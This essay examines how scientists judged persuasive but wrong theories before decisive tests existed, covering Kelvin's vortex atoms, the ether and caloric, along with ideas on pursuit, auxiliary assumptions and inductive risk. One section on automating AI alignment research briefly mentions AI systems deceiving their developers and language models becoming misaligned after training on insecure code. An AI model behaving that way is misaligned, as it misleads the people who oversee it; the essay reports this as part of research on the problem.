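# Expert communities that accepted persuasive but wrong theories before decisive tests existed

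## What it means to accept a theory before it can be tested

In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are tiny rings of rotating fluid, like smoke rings, in a frictionless medium that fills all space. In *The Vortex Atom*, the historian Helge Kragh (2002) counts more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists, most of them trained at Cambridge, who developed the idea in the last quarter of the century. The theory was wrong, and by about 1890 most of them, including Thomson, had given it up.

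These episodes bear on how reliably experts judge a theory when no test can yet correct them. Physicists, doctors, psychologists and biologists have all been in this position. Some of their mistakes ended a few research careers, while others killed patients. Lists of famous blunders are a poor guide to how reliable experts are, because "scientists believed it" can mean anything from having a hunch to running a surgical programme.

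The psychology of expertise gives some reason to worry about how experts judge untested theories. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had spent his studying the skill of people such as fire commanders, yet they mostly agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that how far to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. The expert's own confidence is not a reliable guide. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, and over the years they saw the results of a great many such tests. A physicist judging a theory of matter may see one such theory decisively tested in a career, or none. Judging a theory is not purely a matter of intuition,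 since colleagues can check an argument step by step, but only the historical cases can show how much that helps.

### Acceptance and pursuit

Accepting a theory means treating it as true, or as true enough to act on, while pursuing a theory means working on it because it looks promising, without treating it as true. The philosopher Larry Laudan introduced the distinction in 1977, and Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, explains the problem it addresses. A new theory almost always starts out less tested and less developed than the one it might replace. If scientists worked only on theories that had already been accepted, no new theory would be developed enough to be accepted. Laudan proposed judging acceptance by how many significant problems a theory solves in total, compared with its rivals, and pursuit by how fast it is solving new ones.

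Laudan's example was John Dalton's atomic theory of chemistry. When Dalton proposed it, chemists already had the theory of elective affinities, which held that each element combines more readily with some elements than with others. That theory had a century of support and explained many reactions, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists a way to work out relative atomic weights from the weights of the elements in compounds. A chemist of the time could reasonably have accepted the theory of affinities while doing research on Dalton's theory.

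Fischer points out that a brand-new theory has no rate of progress, so Laudan's standard cannot explain why the first person took it up, and that a good past rate may not continue. But the distinction between pursuit and acceptance does not depend on that standard. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that pursuit is also more than acceptance with a lower threshold, because if only the threshold differed, scientists would always pursue the best-established theory, which the notion of pursuit was meant to avoid. Some reasons, such as a suggestive analogy, count for pursuit and hardly at all for acceptance. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, also mention models that physicists study despite knowing they are false, such as the Ising model of magnetism, which grossly distorts real magnets. A scientist can also work on two incompatible theories in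 the same week, but accepting both would be inconsistent.

Some famous "errors" were cases of people pursuing a theory without accepting it, and these are weak evidence of poor judgement. A mathematician who spent ten years on vortex atoms because the equations were interesting took a chance on an idea that failed. The vortex atom is hard to classify as accepted or only pursued. James Clerk Maxwell praised it highly, but on Kragh's reading he saw it as perhaps more a research programme than a full theory that experiments could test.

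To tell from the historical record whether people accepted a theory or merely pursued it, historians can look for actions that would have been reckless if the theory were false. A surgeon who removes an organ because of a theory has accepted it, whatever doubts he admits in print. Teaching a theory to students as settled, or turning away work on its rivals, is weaker evidence of acceptance. The number of papers proves little, since people also write papers about theories they are merely pursuing.

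### Decisive tests and auxiliary assumptions

A decisive test is an observation, trial or proof whose outcome, whatever it is, would lead most informed people on both sides to the same verdict. The definition has to refer to people as well as to logic because of a difficulty that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century.

A physicist, Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, can never test a hypothesis on its own. To draw a prediction from it, she must add further claims about how her instruments work, what other forces are present, and much else. These further claims are auxiliary assumptions. Suppose that a hypothesis H, together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, implies an observation O:

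(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

If O fails to appear, we can conclude only that at least one item inside the brackets is false, not which one. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is located from disorders affecting the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a classic example from astronomy. Newton's mechanics predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected an auxiliary assumption, that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan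 did not exist. The fault lay in Newton's theory, and the discrepancy had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity. The two discrepancies looked much alike when astronomers found them, and neither showed whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption was wrong.

Duhem went further and denied that physics can have a "crucial experiment". His main example was the dispute over whether light consists of particles, as Newton held, or waves. Newton's theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it would travel more slowly. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem replied that this result refuted Newton's optics only as a whole, including its assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists could have built a new particle theory to fit the result. He added that ruling out particles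 would not prove that light consists of waves, because nobody can be sure of having considered every possibility.

This seems right as a point of logic, but it concerns what an experiment can prove, and a community can reach a sound verdict on evidence that falls short of proof. The two theories of light made opposite predictions, and by Duhem's own account physicists did not think the particle theory worth rescuing, so the test was about as decisive as tests in physics get. His second objection matters more in practice. The winning wave theory held that light travels through an ether, an idea later physicists abandoned, so a test can settle a dispute in favor of a theory that is partly false.

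### Whether a test was impossible, neglected or ignored

Accounts of scientific error tend to treat three different situations as one: no test was possible, a test was possible but nobody did it, or somebody did the test but the community disregarded the result.

The dispute over light began before a decisive test was practicable. François Arago proposed comparing the speed of light in air and in water, but his procedure was impracticable until Foucault modified it. In the meantime, supporters of the wave and particle theories could only weigh arguments and indirect evidence. Errors made under such conditions are the best evidence about unaided judgement, because physicists had nothing else to rely on.

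The early twentieth-century doctors who had patients' teeth and tonsils removed to cure illnesses elsewhere in the body could have tested their theory without new instruments. They could have left a comparable group of patients untreated and counted the recoveries. A community that could test its theory and does not has failed in method, so the episode is not simply evidence that theories are hard to judge. Such cases also show that a sufficiently convincing theory can make a test seem unnecessary, or even cruel to the patients who would go untreated.

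Kahneman and Klein give a small example of a result that changed nothing, from Kahneman's time as a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of knowing was as strong as before. He named it the "illusion of validity". Keeping a belief despite contrary results is not always stubbornness, however. Astronomers who kept Newton's theory despite Mercury's unexplained orbit were repeating the reasoning that had led to the discovery of Neptune. Because of Duhem's point, it is hard to tell at the time whether a community is ignoring a refutation or sensibly waiting for someone to find the faulty auxiliary assumption.

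A single episode can pass through more than one of these situations, so any judgement of it should specify the years in question. The situation also affects the remedy. If surgeons neglect a feasible trial, somebody can run it, but if no test exists, the community can only improve its judgement or postpone the decision.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A community makes a false acceptance when it takes a wrong theory to be right, and a false rejection when it takes a right theory to be wrong. From 1928 to 1934, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built a mathematical theory of testing around these two errors, according to a history in Amstat News. They called rejecting a true hypothesis the first kind of error and accepting a false one the second kind.

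With the evidence held fixed, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. Suppose that experts score theories from 0 to 10 on the available evidence and accept those that reach a certain bar. True theories tend to score higher than false ones, but the evidence is poor, so the scores overlap. Here are some invented numbers:

| Bar for acceptance | False theories accepted | True theories rejected |
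|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 10% | 50% |

Raising the bar from 6 to 8 removes two thirds of the false acceptances and more than doubles the false rejections. Moving the bar reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the experts need evidence that better separates the scores of true theories from those of false ones. With a decisive test, nearly all true theories would score close to 10 and nearly all false ones close to 0, so the position of the bar would hardly matter. The trade-off is therefore most severe where tests are missing. This also makes a history of false acceptances alone misleading, because it suggests that experts should be harder to persuade but omits the resulting increase in false rejections, shown in the right-hand column.

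Separating the pursuit of a theory from its acceptance makes the trade-off much less severe. Barry Marshall and his colleague Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when much of the research favoured stomach acid. Fischer considers their early theory well worth pursuing but not yet acceptable. A community that demands strong evidence for belief but readily supports research can protect itself from false theories without losing true ones. This works only if nobody has to act before the theory is tested. A doctor must either operate or not, so suspending judgement in practice means choosing one of the two.

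The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, that evidence alone cannot determine how much support a theory needs before scientists accept it. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Courts similarly require more proof to convict someone of a crime than to decide a civil dispute over money. On Rudner's view, the same quality of argument might be enough to accept a theory of atoms but not nearly enough to accept a theory of insanity that recommends surgery.

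### Alignment research and its conceptual part

The question has recently come up in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. One leading proposal is to have AI systems do an increasing share of alignment research. They could produce theory much faster than people can check it, and neither experiment nor proof could settle all of it. Human researchers would then have to decide what to accept largely by reading and thinking. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that acting on a wrong judgment could be catastrophic before anyone noticed the error.

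Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical alignment research from conceptual alignment research, which people can judge only by thinking about it. The finding that language models become misaligned after further training on insecure computer code is empirical, because other researchers can repeat and vary the experiment. Conceptual work includes attempts to define precisely what an agent is, arguments about how a future system might become dangerous, and proposals for controlling systems that nobody can yet build. Research belongs in this category because of how it can be checked, not because of how deep the thinking is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would not count, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. Some ideas about AI systems that deceive their developers began as pure theory but became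 testable as the systems improved. The important question for Carlsmith is whether a test is available by the time people need the answer.

Carlsmith considers philosophy, futurism and some political debate the closest comparisons to conceptual alignment research, and thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging work in these areas. Disagreement in them is wide and persistent, although philosophers agree to a reasonable extent on which work is good. People in the alignment field also disagree about how much conceptual research alignment needs. Some think such research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith expects it to matter on the way to safe superintelligence, but is cautiously optimistic that mostly empirical work could produce AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers.

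## Kelvin's vortex atoms and the appeal of elegant mathematics

The vortex atom theory came from mathematics, and for most of its history physicists had little else to judge it by. In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who had come to the subject through his research on sound, published theorems about spinning fluids, without suggesting that they had anything to do with atoms.

### From smoke rings to atoms

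Helmholtz's theorems concern a perfect fluid, which cannot be compressed and has no friction. A line that follows the axis of spin from point to point in the fluid is a vortex line, and a thin bundle of such lines is a vortex filament. If the filament has cross-section A and the fluid inside it spins with angular velocity ω, then its strength is

strength = ω × A

Helmholtz proved that this strength is the same all along the filament and never changes. A filament therefore cannot stop inside the fluid, because ω would become infinite as A shrank to nothing. It must either end at the fluid's boundary or close on itself to form a ring. Because the strength is constant, nothing within the fluid can create or destroy a ring. Kelvin, who published as William Thomson until 1892, later condensed these results into a single theorem. It states that the circulation, which is the fluid's velocity added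 up along a closed loop of fluid particles, stays the same however the loop drifts and stretches.

Kelvin had read Helmholtz's paper by 1859 without connecting it to the nature of matter. In January 1867 his friend Peter Guthrie Tait, a physicist at Edinburgh, showed him smoke rings. Tait made them by striking a cloth stretched over the back of a smoke-filled box with a hole in the front. *William Thomson* (Silliman, 1963) describes what Kelvin saw. When one ring chased another, the leading ring widened and slowed down while the other shrank, sped up and passed through it. Rings that met at an angle glanced off each other and quivered. When someone tried to cut a ring with a knife, it moved away or wriggled around the blade.

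Smoke rings fade because air has friction. In a perfect fluid they would last forever, and Kelvin inferred that atoms might be such rings. He announced the idea the following month in *On Vortex Atoms*, where he complained that the usual hard, indivisible atom explained nothing. Supporters of the hard atom explained the elasticity of gases, for example, by assuming that the atoms themselves were elastic. A vortex atom would get its elasticity and all its other properties from motion alone.

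The theory promised to explain three facts. Atoms are permanent, and so are vortex rings. There are many elements, and a filament can be knotted or linked with others in endless ways, none of which can turn into another because filaments cannot pass through each other. Each element gives off light at its own fixed frequencies, which suggested that its atoms vibrate at definite rates, and the smoke rings visibly vibrated.

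Sodium's yellow light consists of two almost identical frequencies of about equal brightness. Kelvin thought it unlikely that a single ring could vibrate in two such similar ways, so he proposed that the sodium atom was two rings linked like a chain. But he had worked out the vibrations only for an infinitely long straight vortex, where a ripple with i crests around the circumference vibrates i − 1 times per rotation. He had not solved the problem for one ring, let alone two, so he was choosing a shape that seemed likely to fit the sodium lines rather than predicting them from the theory. By April he had added a note that a single filament might be enough to explain them.

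### Mass, gravitation and gases

The vortex atom theory never explained why matter has the mass it does. Physicists took the ether to be extremely thin, so it was hard to see how atoms made of it could form something as dense as lead. In 1896 the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald, who supported the theory, calculated that a mercury atom would need about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom to have the right weight, a ratio that disagreed with experiment.

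Gravity was a worse problem for the theory. Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists must reject the theory at once if someone showed that it could not explain gravity. This standard was less strict than it sounds, because nobody could prove that an explanation was impossible without being able to solve the theory's equations. William Hicks, a mathematical physicist at Sheffield, made the most serious attempt at an explanation. He supposed that atoms were hollow vortices pulsating in the ether. His force law also implied a "negative" matter that would repel ordinary matter.

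James Clerk Maxwell raised a more precise objection in 1877. According to the physics of the time, a gas shares its energy equally among all the independent ways its molecules can move. If there are n of these, the ratio of the gas's specific heats (the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume) is

(n + 2) / n

For gases with two-atom molecules, experiments gave a ratio of about 1.41, which corresponds to n of about 5. A vortex ring can vibrate in infinitely many ways, so n would be enormous and the ratio would be close to 1. The same vibrations that made the vortex atom attractive for explaining spectra made it fail as a theory of gases. The Cambridge physicist J. J. Thomson (no relation to Kelvin) replied by denying that energy is shared equally. Quantum theory later showed that this auxiliary assumption fails for fast vibrations, so Thomson's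 doubt was reasonable, even though the vortex atom was wrong.

### J. J. Thomson's vortex chemistry

J. J. Thomson did more than anyone else to connect the theory with measurements. His *Treatise on the Motion of Vortex Rings* (1883), written when he was about 25, won Cambridge's Adams Prize. In *The Vortex Theory of Atoms*, Van der Laan (2012) considers it the high point of work on the theory. Most of the treatise is hydrodynamics, but the last part applies the results to gases and chemistry.

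Thomson calculated that up to six equal vortices could circulate stably around a ring, but seven could not. If each vortex accounts for one chemical bond, no atom should hold more than six others. This agreed with the known gaseous compounds, among which only a chloride of tungsten reached six. But the scheme gave nitrogen and phosphorus a single bond each, which chemists knew to be wrong. Thomson also pictured chemical combination as two rings travelling together and occasionally separating, and in 1884 he obtained good agreement with data on iodine vapour. But as Kragh points out in *The Vortex Atom*, the equations did not require atoms to be vortices, so this agreement was hardly evidence that they were.

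One consequence of the treatise's theory nearly refuted it. A vortex ring slows down as it gains energy, so the molecules of a vortex gas should move more slowly when the gas is heated. Osborne Reynolds, reviewing the book in 1883, argued that sound cannot travel faster than the molecules that carry it, yet sound travels faster in a warmer gas. He called this a "crucial test" and judged that the theory had failed it. FitzGerald accepted the argument against simple rings and concluded that atoms must be some more complicated kind of vortex. This was legitimate, for the reason Duhem gave. But the theory by then included hollow vortices and "vortex sponges", and Hicks later added spirals, so its supporters could always blame a failed prediction on the choice of vortex.

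### Who took it up

The theory never had a large following, even in physics. A Royal Society catalogue lists 154 nineteenth-century papers on vortex motion and vortex theories. Kragh estimates that perhaps a third of them dealt with the vortex atom, and that about 25 people contributed to the theory or advocated it. Van der Laan reports more than a hundred papers by 1888, which may reflect a looser count, since many papers mentioned vortex atoms in an opening remark and then turned to pure hydrodynamics.

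Almost all these people were British, including some of the country's best physicists, and the theory suited their tastes. Falconer (2019), in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, explains that the leading Scottish physicists distrusted forces acting across empty space and preferred to explain phenomena by motion in a continuous medium. The vortex atom gave them separate, lasting particles inside such a medium while still letting them use calculus. A few Americans also admired the theory, some of them after its founders had given it up. The chemist Francis Venable wrote as late as 1904 that it seemed to explain all known facts.

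German physicists mostly ignored the vortex atom theory. Helmholtz never endorsed Kelvin's use of his theorems. Gustav Kirchhoff, a founder of spectrum analysis, reportedly said in private that he liked the theory and wished it could explain gravitation, but he left it out of his lectures on vortex motion. Oskar Emil Meyer praised it in his 1877 textbook on gases as the beginning of a future theory, but dropped the remark from the 1899 edition. Van der Laan attributes this coolness to German physicists having become critical of theories in reaction to *Naturphilosophie*, the speculative Romantic philosophy of nature.

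The Germans had the same mathematics and the same data on gases and spectra as the British, and no additional evidence against the vortex atom. But the two countries differed in training and taste, and Kelvin had immense authority in Britain. This suggests that much of the theory's persuasive force there came from these factors rather than from the evidence.

### "The mathematics is not ready"

Supporters said little about the theory's predictions. Maxwell gave the best argument for it in an encyclopaedia article of 1875. He argued that other theorists could invent a new force whenever a new phenomenon required one, but once a vortex atom was moving, the laws of the fluid fixed all its properties. He thought the mathematical difficulties enormous, "but the glory of surmounting them would be unique". This was a good reason to find the theory attractive, since a theory with nothing to adjust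 is easier to refute. The argument applied much less well to the later versions. Hicks admitted that his denser or hollow cores made the theory somewhat less simple, but supporters continued to praise it.

Much of that praise was aesthetic. The physicist Oliver Lodge wrote in 1883 that one might almost say the theory "deserves to be true". Around the turn of the century, the American physicist Albert Michelson similarly said that a theory "ought to be true even if it is not", but the longer quotation in Silliman shows that he meant a larger idea, that everything in physics is motion in a single ether, with vortex atoms as one part of it.

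When critics pointed to the lack of results, defenders usually answered that the mathematics was not ready. Kelvin blamed "the weakness of mathematics" as early as 1872. Tait thought that a full analysis of two colliding rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations, but he did not see this as a reason to despair. Hicks argued in 1895 that physicists could not test the theory until its mathematics had advanced, and that for now "the mathematicians must lead the attack". Silas Holman, a retired physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1898 that the failure to explain several classes of phenomena "constitutes no disproof".

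These claims were largely true, since the equations were very hard and Holman was right about disproof. But the same defence works equally well for a false theory if its mathematics is difficult enough, so it is at most a reason to do more mathematics. It also undermines any case for accepting the theory, because if nobody can work out what a theory implies, nobody knows whether it agrees with the facts.

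Some contemporaries saw the problem. Maxwell, despite his admiration, joked to Tait in 1867 that Kelvin's project was like spinning ropes from sea sand. The mathematician William Clifford objected that a perfect fluid is a mathematical fiction, extrapolated from real fluids, all of which have friction. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, reviewing Holman's book in 1899, dismissed the vortex atom as "a priori metaphysics".

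### How it ended and what survived

The theory declined without any experiment refuting it. Kelvin told an acquaintance in 1886 that it had disappointed him because it did not explain inertia or gravitation. About a year later he concluded that even the simple circular ring was unstable and would eventually dissipate, so vortex atoms would have lacked the permanence that first attracted him to them. But he never published a proof, and Kragh suspects that he had only failed to prove the ring stable, not shown that it was unstable. J. J. Thomson left vortices out of his 1888 book on physics and chemistry, though ten years later he still knew of no phenomenon "manifestly incapable of being explained" by them. Hicks published the last serious attempt to develop the theory in 1898.

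According to Kragh, most supporters of the vortex atom theory had gradually abandoned it by about 1890 because it was making no progress. The dates fit this account better than Silliman's view that J. J. Thomson's work on the electron in 1897 doomed the theory. Electrons mattered mainly because they gave physicists with the same ambitions something more productive to work on. One American chemistry textbook included vortex atoms in its 1902 edition and had replaced them with electrons by 1907.

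The mathematics of vortex atoms long outlasted the physical theory. Tait began classifying knots in 1876 in the hope of matching them to the elements, and helped found knot theory. His later papers on knots, from 1884 and 1885, did not mention vortex atoms. Kelvin's circulation theorem and the work on the stability of vortices became part of fluid dynamics, and J. J. Thomson adapted his vortex calculations for his 1904 electron model of the atom.

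### Accepted or only pursued?

Physicists may well have pursued the vortex atom without accepting it. Kragh notes that they called it "promising" or "suggestive", but seldom "correct". Kelvin's paper on vortex motion, written soon after he announced the idea, opens with the hypothesis and then presents some fifty pages of equations without mentioning atoms. In 1881 he said the theory would remain a dream until it could explain gravitation, electricity and much else. Silliman concludes that nobody, perhaps not even Kelvin, was thoroughly persuaded.

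Some evidence points the other way. In 1867 Kelvin called Helmholtz's rings "the only true atoms". In 1881, the year he called the theory a dream, his remaining argument for it was that no other theory of matter was possible. Pattison Muir, a Cambridge chemist, put J. J. Thomson's version into a textbook. FitzGerald said in 1888 that fluid motion seemed almost certain to explain the universe. In 1890 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney thought it "pretty certain" that the vortex theories, "or something like them", were the true account of nature.

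Stoney's qualification probably comes closest to what these physicists believed. Few of them were committed to any particular vortex model, and they changed the details freely. Many were much surer that matter is some kind of motion in an ether, and the failure of a particular model never threatened that belief. They mostly pursued the specific vortex atom without accepting it, so it is weak evidence that physicists accept false theories because the mathematics is beautiful. Their broader belief about matter and the ether looks much more like acceptance of a false theory.

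## Correct predictions from the ether and caloric theories

Physicists had much better reasons to believe in the ether than in vortex atoms. Theories that assumed an ether repeatedly predicted effects that nobody had seen, and experimenters then found them. The theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, popular from about the 1780s to the 1840s, was similarly successful. Neither the ether nor caloric exists, so both cases test how much a correct prediction should count in a theory's favour.

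### Fresnel's waves and Maxwell's medium

Sound travels through air, so physicists who thought light was a wave assumed that something filled space to carry it. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel, a French civil engineer, entered a wave theory in a Paris Academy of Sciences prize competition on diffraction, the bending of light around edges. He treated every unobstructed point of a wave as a source of new small waves and added these together, so that waves arriving out of step cancelled each other.

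One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, favoured Newton's theory that light consists of particles. He applied Fresnel's method to the shadow of a small round disc. The centre of the shadow is equally far from every point on the disc's rim, so waves passing the rim arrive at the centre in step and should make it as bright as if the disc were absent. Poisson thought this absurd. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and saw the bright spot. Fresnel won the prize, although Poisson did not change his mind. In 1832 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton deduced from Fresnel's theory that a thin ray entering certain crystals in a particular direction would spread into a hollow cone. Humphrey Lloyd observed the cone within months.

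Fresnel also needed to explain why the Earth's motion through the ether had so little effect on optical experiments. He proposed that a moving transparent body carries the ether inside it along at a fraction of its own speed:

fraction = 1 − 1/n²

where n is the body's refractive index. For water, n is about 4/3 and the fraction is 7/16, or about 44%. The idea looked contrived, but in 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau tested it by sending light through flowing water, one beam with the current and one against it. The difference between the beams was close to what Fresnel's fraction implied and about half of what complete dragging would have produced. Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), cited Fizeau's result and their own confirmation of it. They wrote that Fresnel's hypothesis, "notwithstanding its seeming improbability, must be considered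 as fully proved".

In the early 1860s James Clerk Maxwell based a theory of electricity and magnetism on a mechanical medium. He used only electrical and magnetic measurements to calculate how fast a disturbance would travel through it, and the result was within about 2% of Fizeau's measured speed of light. Maxwell inferred that light is a wave in the same medium. In 1878 he wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets and the stars. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, denies that Maxwell or his followers gave up the ether before Einstein. Later writers have often described Maxwell's theory as replacing the ether with an electromagnetic field that exists in its own right, a history Wright calls badly distorted.

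### Michelson and Morley's experiment

If the ether is at rest and the Earth moves through it at about 30 km/s, light in a laboratory should take slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of motion than across it. Michelson's apparatus split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along arms at right angles, and recombined them to form a pattern of light and dark fringes. The pattern moves by one fringe when the difference between the two paths changes by one wavelength.

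Let each arm have length L, let c be the speed of light in the ether and let v be the speed of the apparatus. Along the direction of motion, light gains on the far mirror at speed c − v and meets the returning apparatus at c + v. The round trip takes

L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/c²)

In the other arm, the mirror moves sideways while the light is on its way, so the light has to follow a slanted path. Its speed across the apparatus is only √(c² − v²), and the round trip takes

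2L/√(c² − v²) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/2c²)

Multiplying the difference between these times by c gives a difference in path of Lv²/c². Turning the apparatus through 90° exchanges the arms and reverses the difference, so the total change is twice as large. Dividing by the wavelength λ gives the number of fringes by which the pattern should move:

shift = 2Lv²/(λc²)

For an interferometer with 11 m arms, moving through the ether at v = 30 km/s and using light with a wavelength of 550 nm, v²/c² is 10⁻⁸ and the expected shift is 0.4 of a fringe.

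Michelson had tried this alone in 1881, but he overlooked the slanted path and so expected twice the correct shift. The correct shift for that apparatus was only 0.04 of a fringe, and city vibrations disturbed the fringes even at two in the morning. For the 1887 experiment, he and Morley mounted the optics on a block of stone 1.5 m square, floating on mercury, and reflected the light back and forth so that its path was about ten times longer. They kept the stone turning once every six minutes and read the position of the fringes at sixteen points on each turn.

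The shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4 of a fringe, and probably less than a fortieth, or 0.01. The shift depends on the square of the speed, so the limit on the speed itself is looser. Michelson and Morley concluded that the Earth's speed relative to the ether was probably less than a sixth of its orbital speed. They also recognised that the solar system's motion might have cancelled the Earth's orbital motion that July, and planned to repeat the measurements every three months.

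Michelson and Morley set out to test one of Fresnel's two hypotheses, that the ether outside transparent bodies is at rest. They thought their result refuted his explanation of aberration, the slight shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the Earth's motion. In the main rival theory, proposed by George Stokes, the ether near the ground moves with the Earth, but the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already shown that Stokes's assumptions contradicted each other. Even so, Michelson and Morley did not conclude that there was no ether. They suggested trying again on a mountain top, where the ether might be moving past more freely.

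FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 independently found a way to keep a stationary ether. They proposed that a body moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion, by the factor √(1 − v²/c²) in Lorentz's exact version. The interferometer arm pointing that way is then shorter by just enough to make the two travel times equal, and the shift disappears. The effect is tiny, about 6 cm over the diameter of the Earth. Lorentz argued that it was plausible if the forces holding a solid together travel through the ether as electric forces do. This was a new auxiliary assumption, of the kind that had led to the discovery of Neptune. When further experiments also failed to detect motion through the ether, Lorentz extended his theory until, by 1904, it implied that almost no experiment could detect this motion.

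In 1905, Einstein assumed instead that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving uniformly, and that light in empty space has the same speed for all of them. An observer moving with Michelson's apparatus then finds that light travels at c along both arms, so there should be no shift. An observer whom the apparatus passes still measures the contraction, but it follows from how the two observers measure time and distance and requires no medium. Einstein called the ether superfluous. His theory and Lorentz's predicted the same result for Michelson and Morley's experiment, so the experiment could not show which was right, and Lorentz continued to believe in an ether for the rest of his life.

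### Heat as a fluid

In the eighteenth century the Scottish chemist Joseph Black found that heat behaves like a quantity of something. When he mixed hot and cold substances, the heat that one lost was equal to the heat that the other gained. Melting ice absorbed heat without getting warmer, and the water gave the heat back when it froze. Antoine Lavoisier treated heat as a substance, which he called caloric, and gave it a role in his new chemistry. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes Lavoisier's caloric as a weightless fluid whose total amount never changes. Its particles repelled each other and were attracted to ordinary matter. In this theory, a heated body expanded because the caloric in it pushed outwards, and melting ice stayed cold because the caloric combined with the water in a hidden, or "latent", form.

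The rival view was that heat is a motion of the particles of matter. Mendoza (1961), in *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics*, argues that French physicists were more careful than textbook histories suggest when they present caloric as a rather naive theory that lost to the rival view as soon as anyone did the right experiment. In a joint memoir of the 1780s, Laplace and Lavoisier set out both views and declined to choose between them, and their successors continued to treat the two as aspects of a single cause. British chemists mostly adopted caloric without this caution.

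Laplace's greatest success with caloric theory was correcting Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton had calculated the speed as √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ is its density. At 0 °C this gives about 280 m/s, but the measured speed is 331 m/s. Newton had in effect assumed that the air's temperature stays constant when a sound wave compresses it. Laplace argued that the compression squeezes out caloric and warms the air, and that it happens too quickly for the heat to escape.

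For a gas, a small amount of added heat dq is related to changes in pressure and volume by

dq = (C_V/R) V dP + (C_P/R) P dV

where C_V and C_P are the gas's specific heats at constant volume and at constant pressure, and R is the gas constant. If no heat enters or leaves, dq is zero, and the equation becomes

dP/P = −γ dV/V, with γ = C_P/C_V

For air γ is about 1.4, so a sudden squeeze that reduces the volume by 1% raises the pressure by 1.4%, where Newton's assumption gives 1%. The air is stiffer by a factor of 1.4, which multiplies the speed of sound by √1.4, or about 1.18:

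280 m/s × 1.18 ≈ 331 m/s

Laplace's correction removed a discrepancy between the formula and the measured speed of sound in air that had lasted more than a century, and it used a ratio that experimenters could measure without sound experiments. In their memoir of the 1820s, translated in *On the velocity of sound in water* (2017), Daniel Colladon and Charles Sturm wrote that Laplace had proved that the heat of compression reconciles the formula with experiment. They applied the same reasoning to water, where the formula gave the observed speed without any correction for heat. This supported their finding that compressing water releases very little heat.

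Another calculation gave a wrong result that an experiment appeared to confirm. Laplace and Poisson assumed that the heat in a gas depends only on its present pressure and volume, as it would if heat were a fluid that the gas contained. With one further simplifying assumption, Laplace deduced that the specific heat of air falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the pressure. François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard had measured specific heats in 1812 with a well-designed apparatus, and most of their results were accurate. Their only test of air at higher pressure, about 30% above normal, showed a fall of about 10%, almost exactly what Laplace's formula predicted, but the specific heat of air hardly changes with pressure. Mendoza calls this mistaken measurement one of the caloric theory's cornerstones for years afterwards.

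### Carnot, Joule and the end of caloric

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used caloric theory to work out the most that a steam engine could do. He thought that caloric drives an engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one without being used up, much as falling water drives a mill. From this he argued that no engine could do more work than an ideal reversible one operating between the same two temperatures, whatever substance it contained. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013) quotes him as saying that nobody had ever questioned the conservation of heat in such a process. But he added that the foundations of the theory of heat needed careful examination, and he became more doubtful while the book was in press. He had written in his manuscript that his main law seemed "beyond doubt", but in print he said that it needed new verification. He later wrote in his private notes that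 heat and work can be converted into each other.

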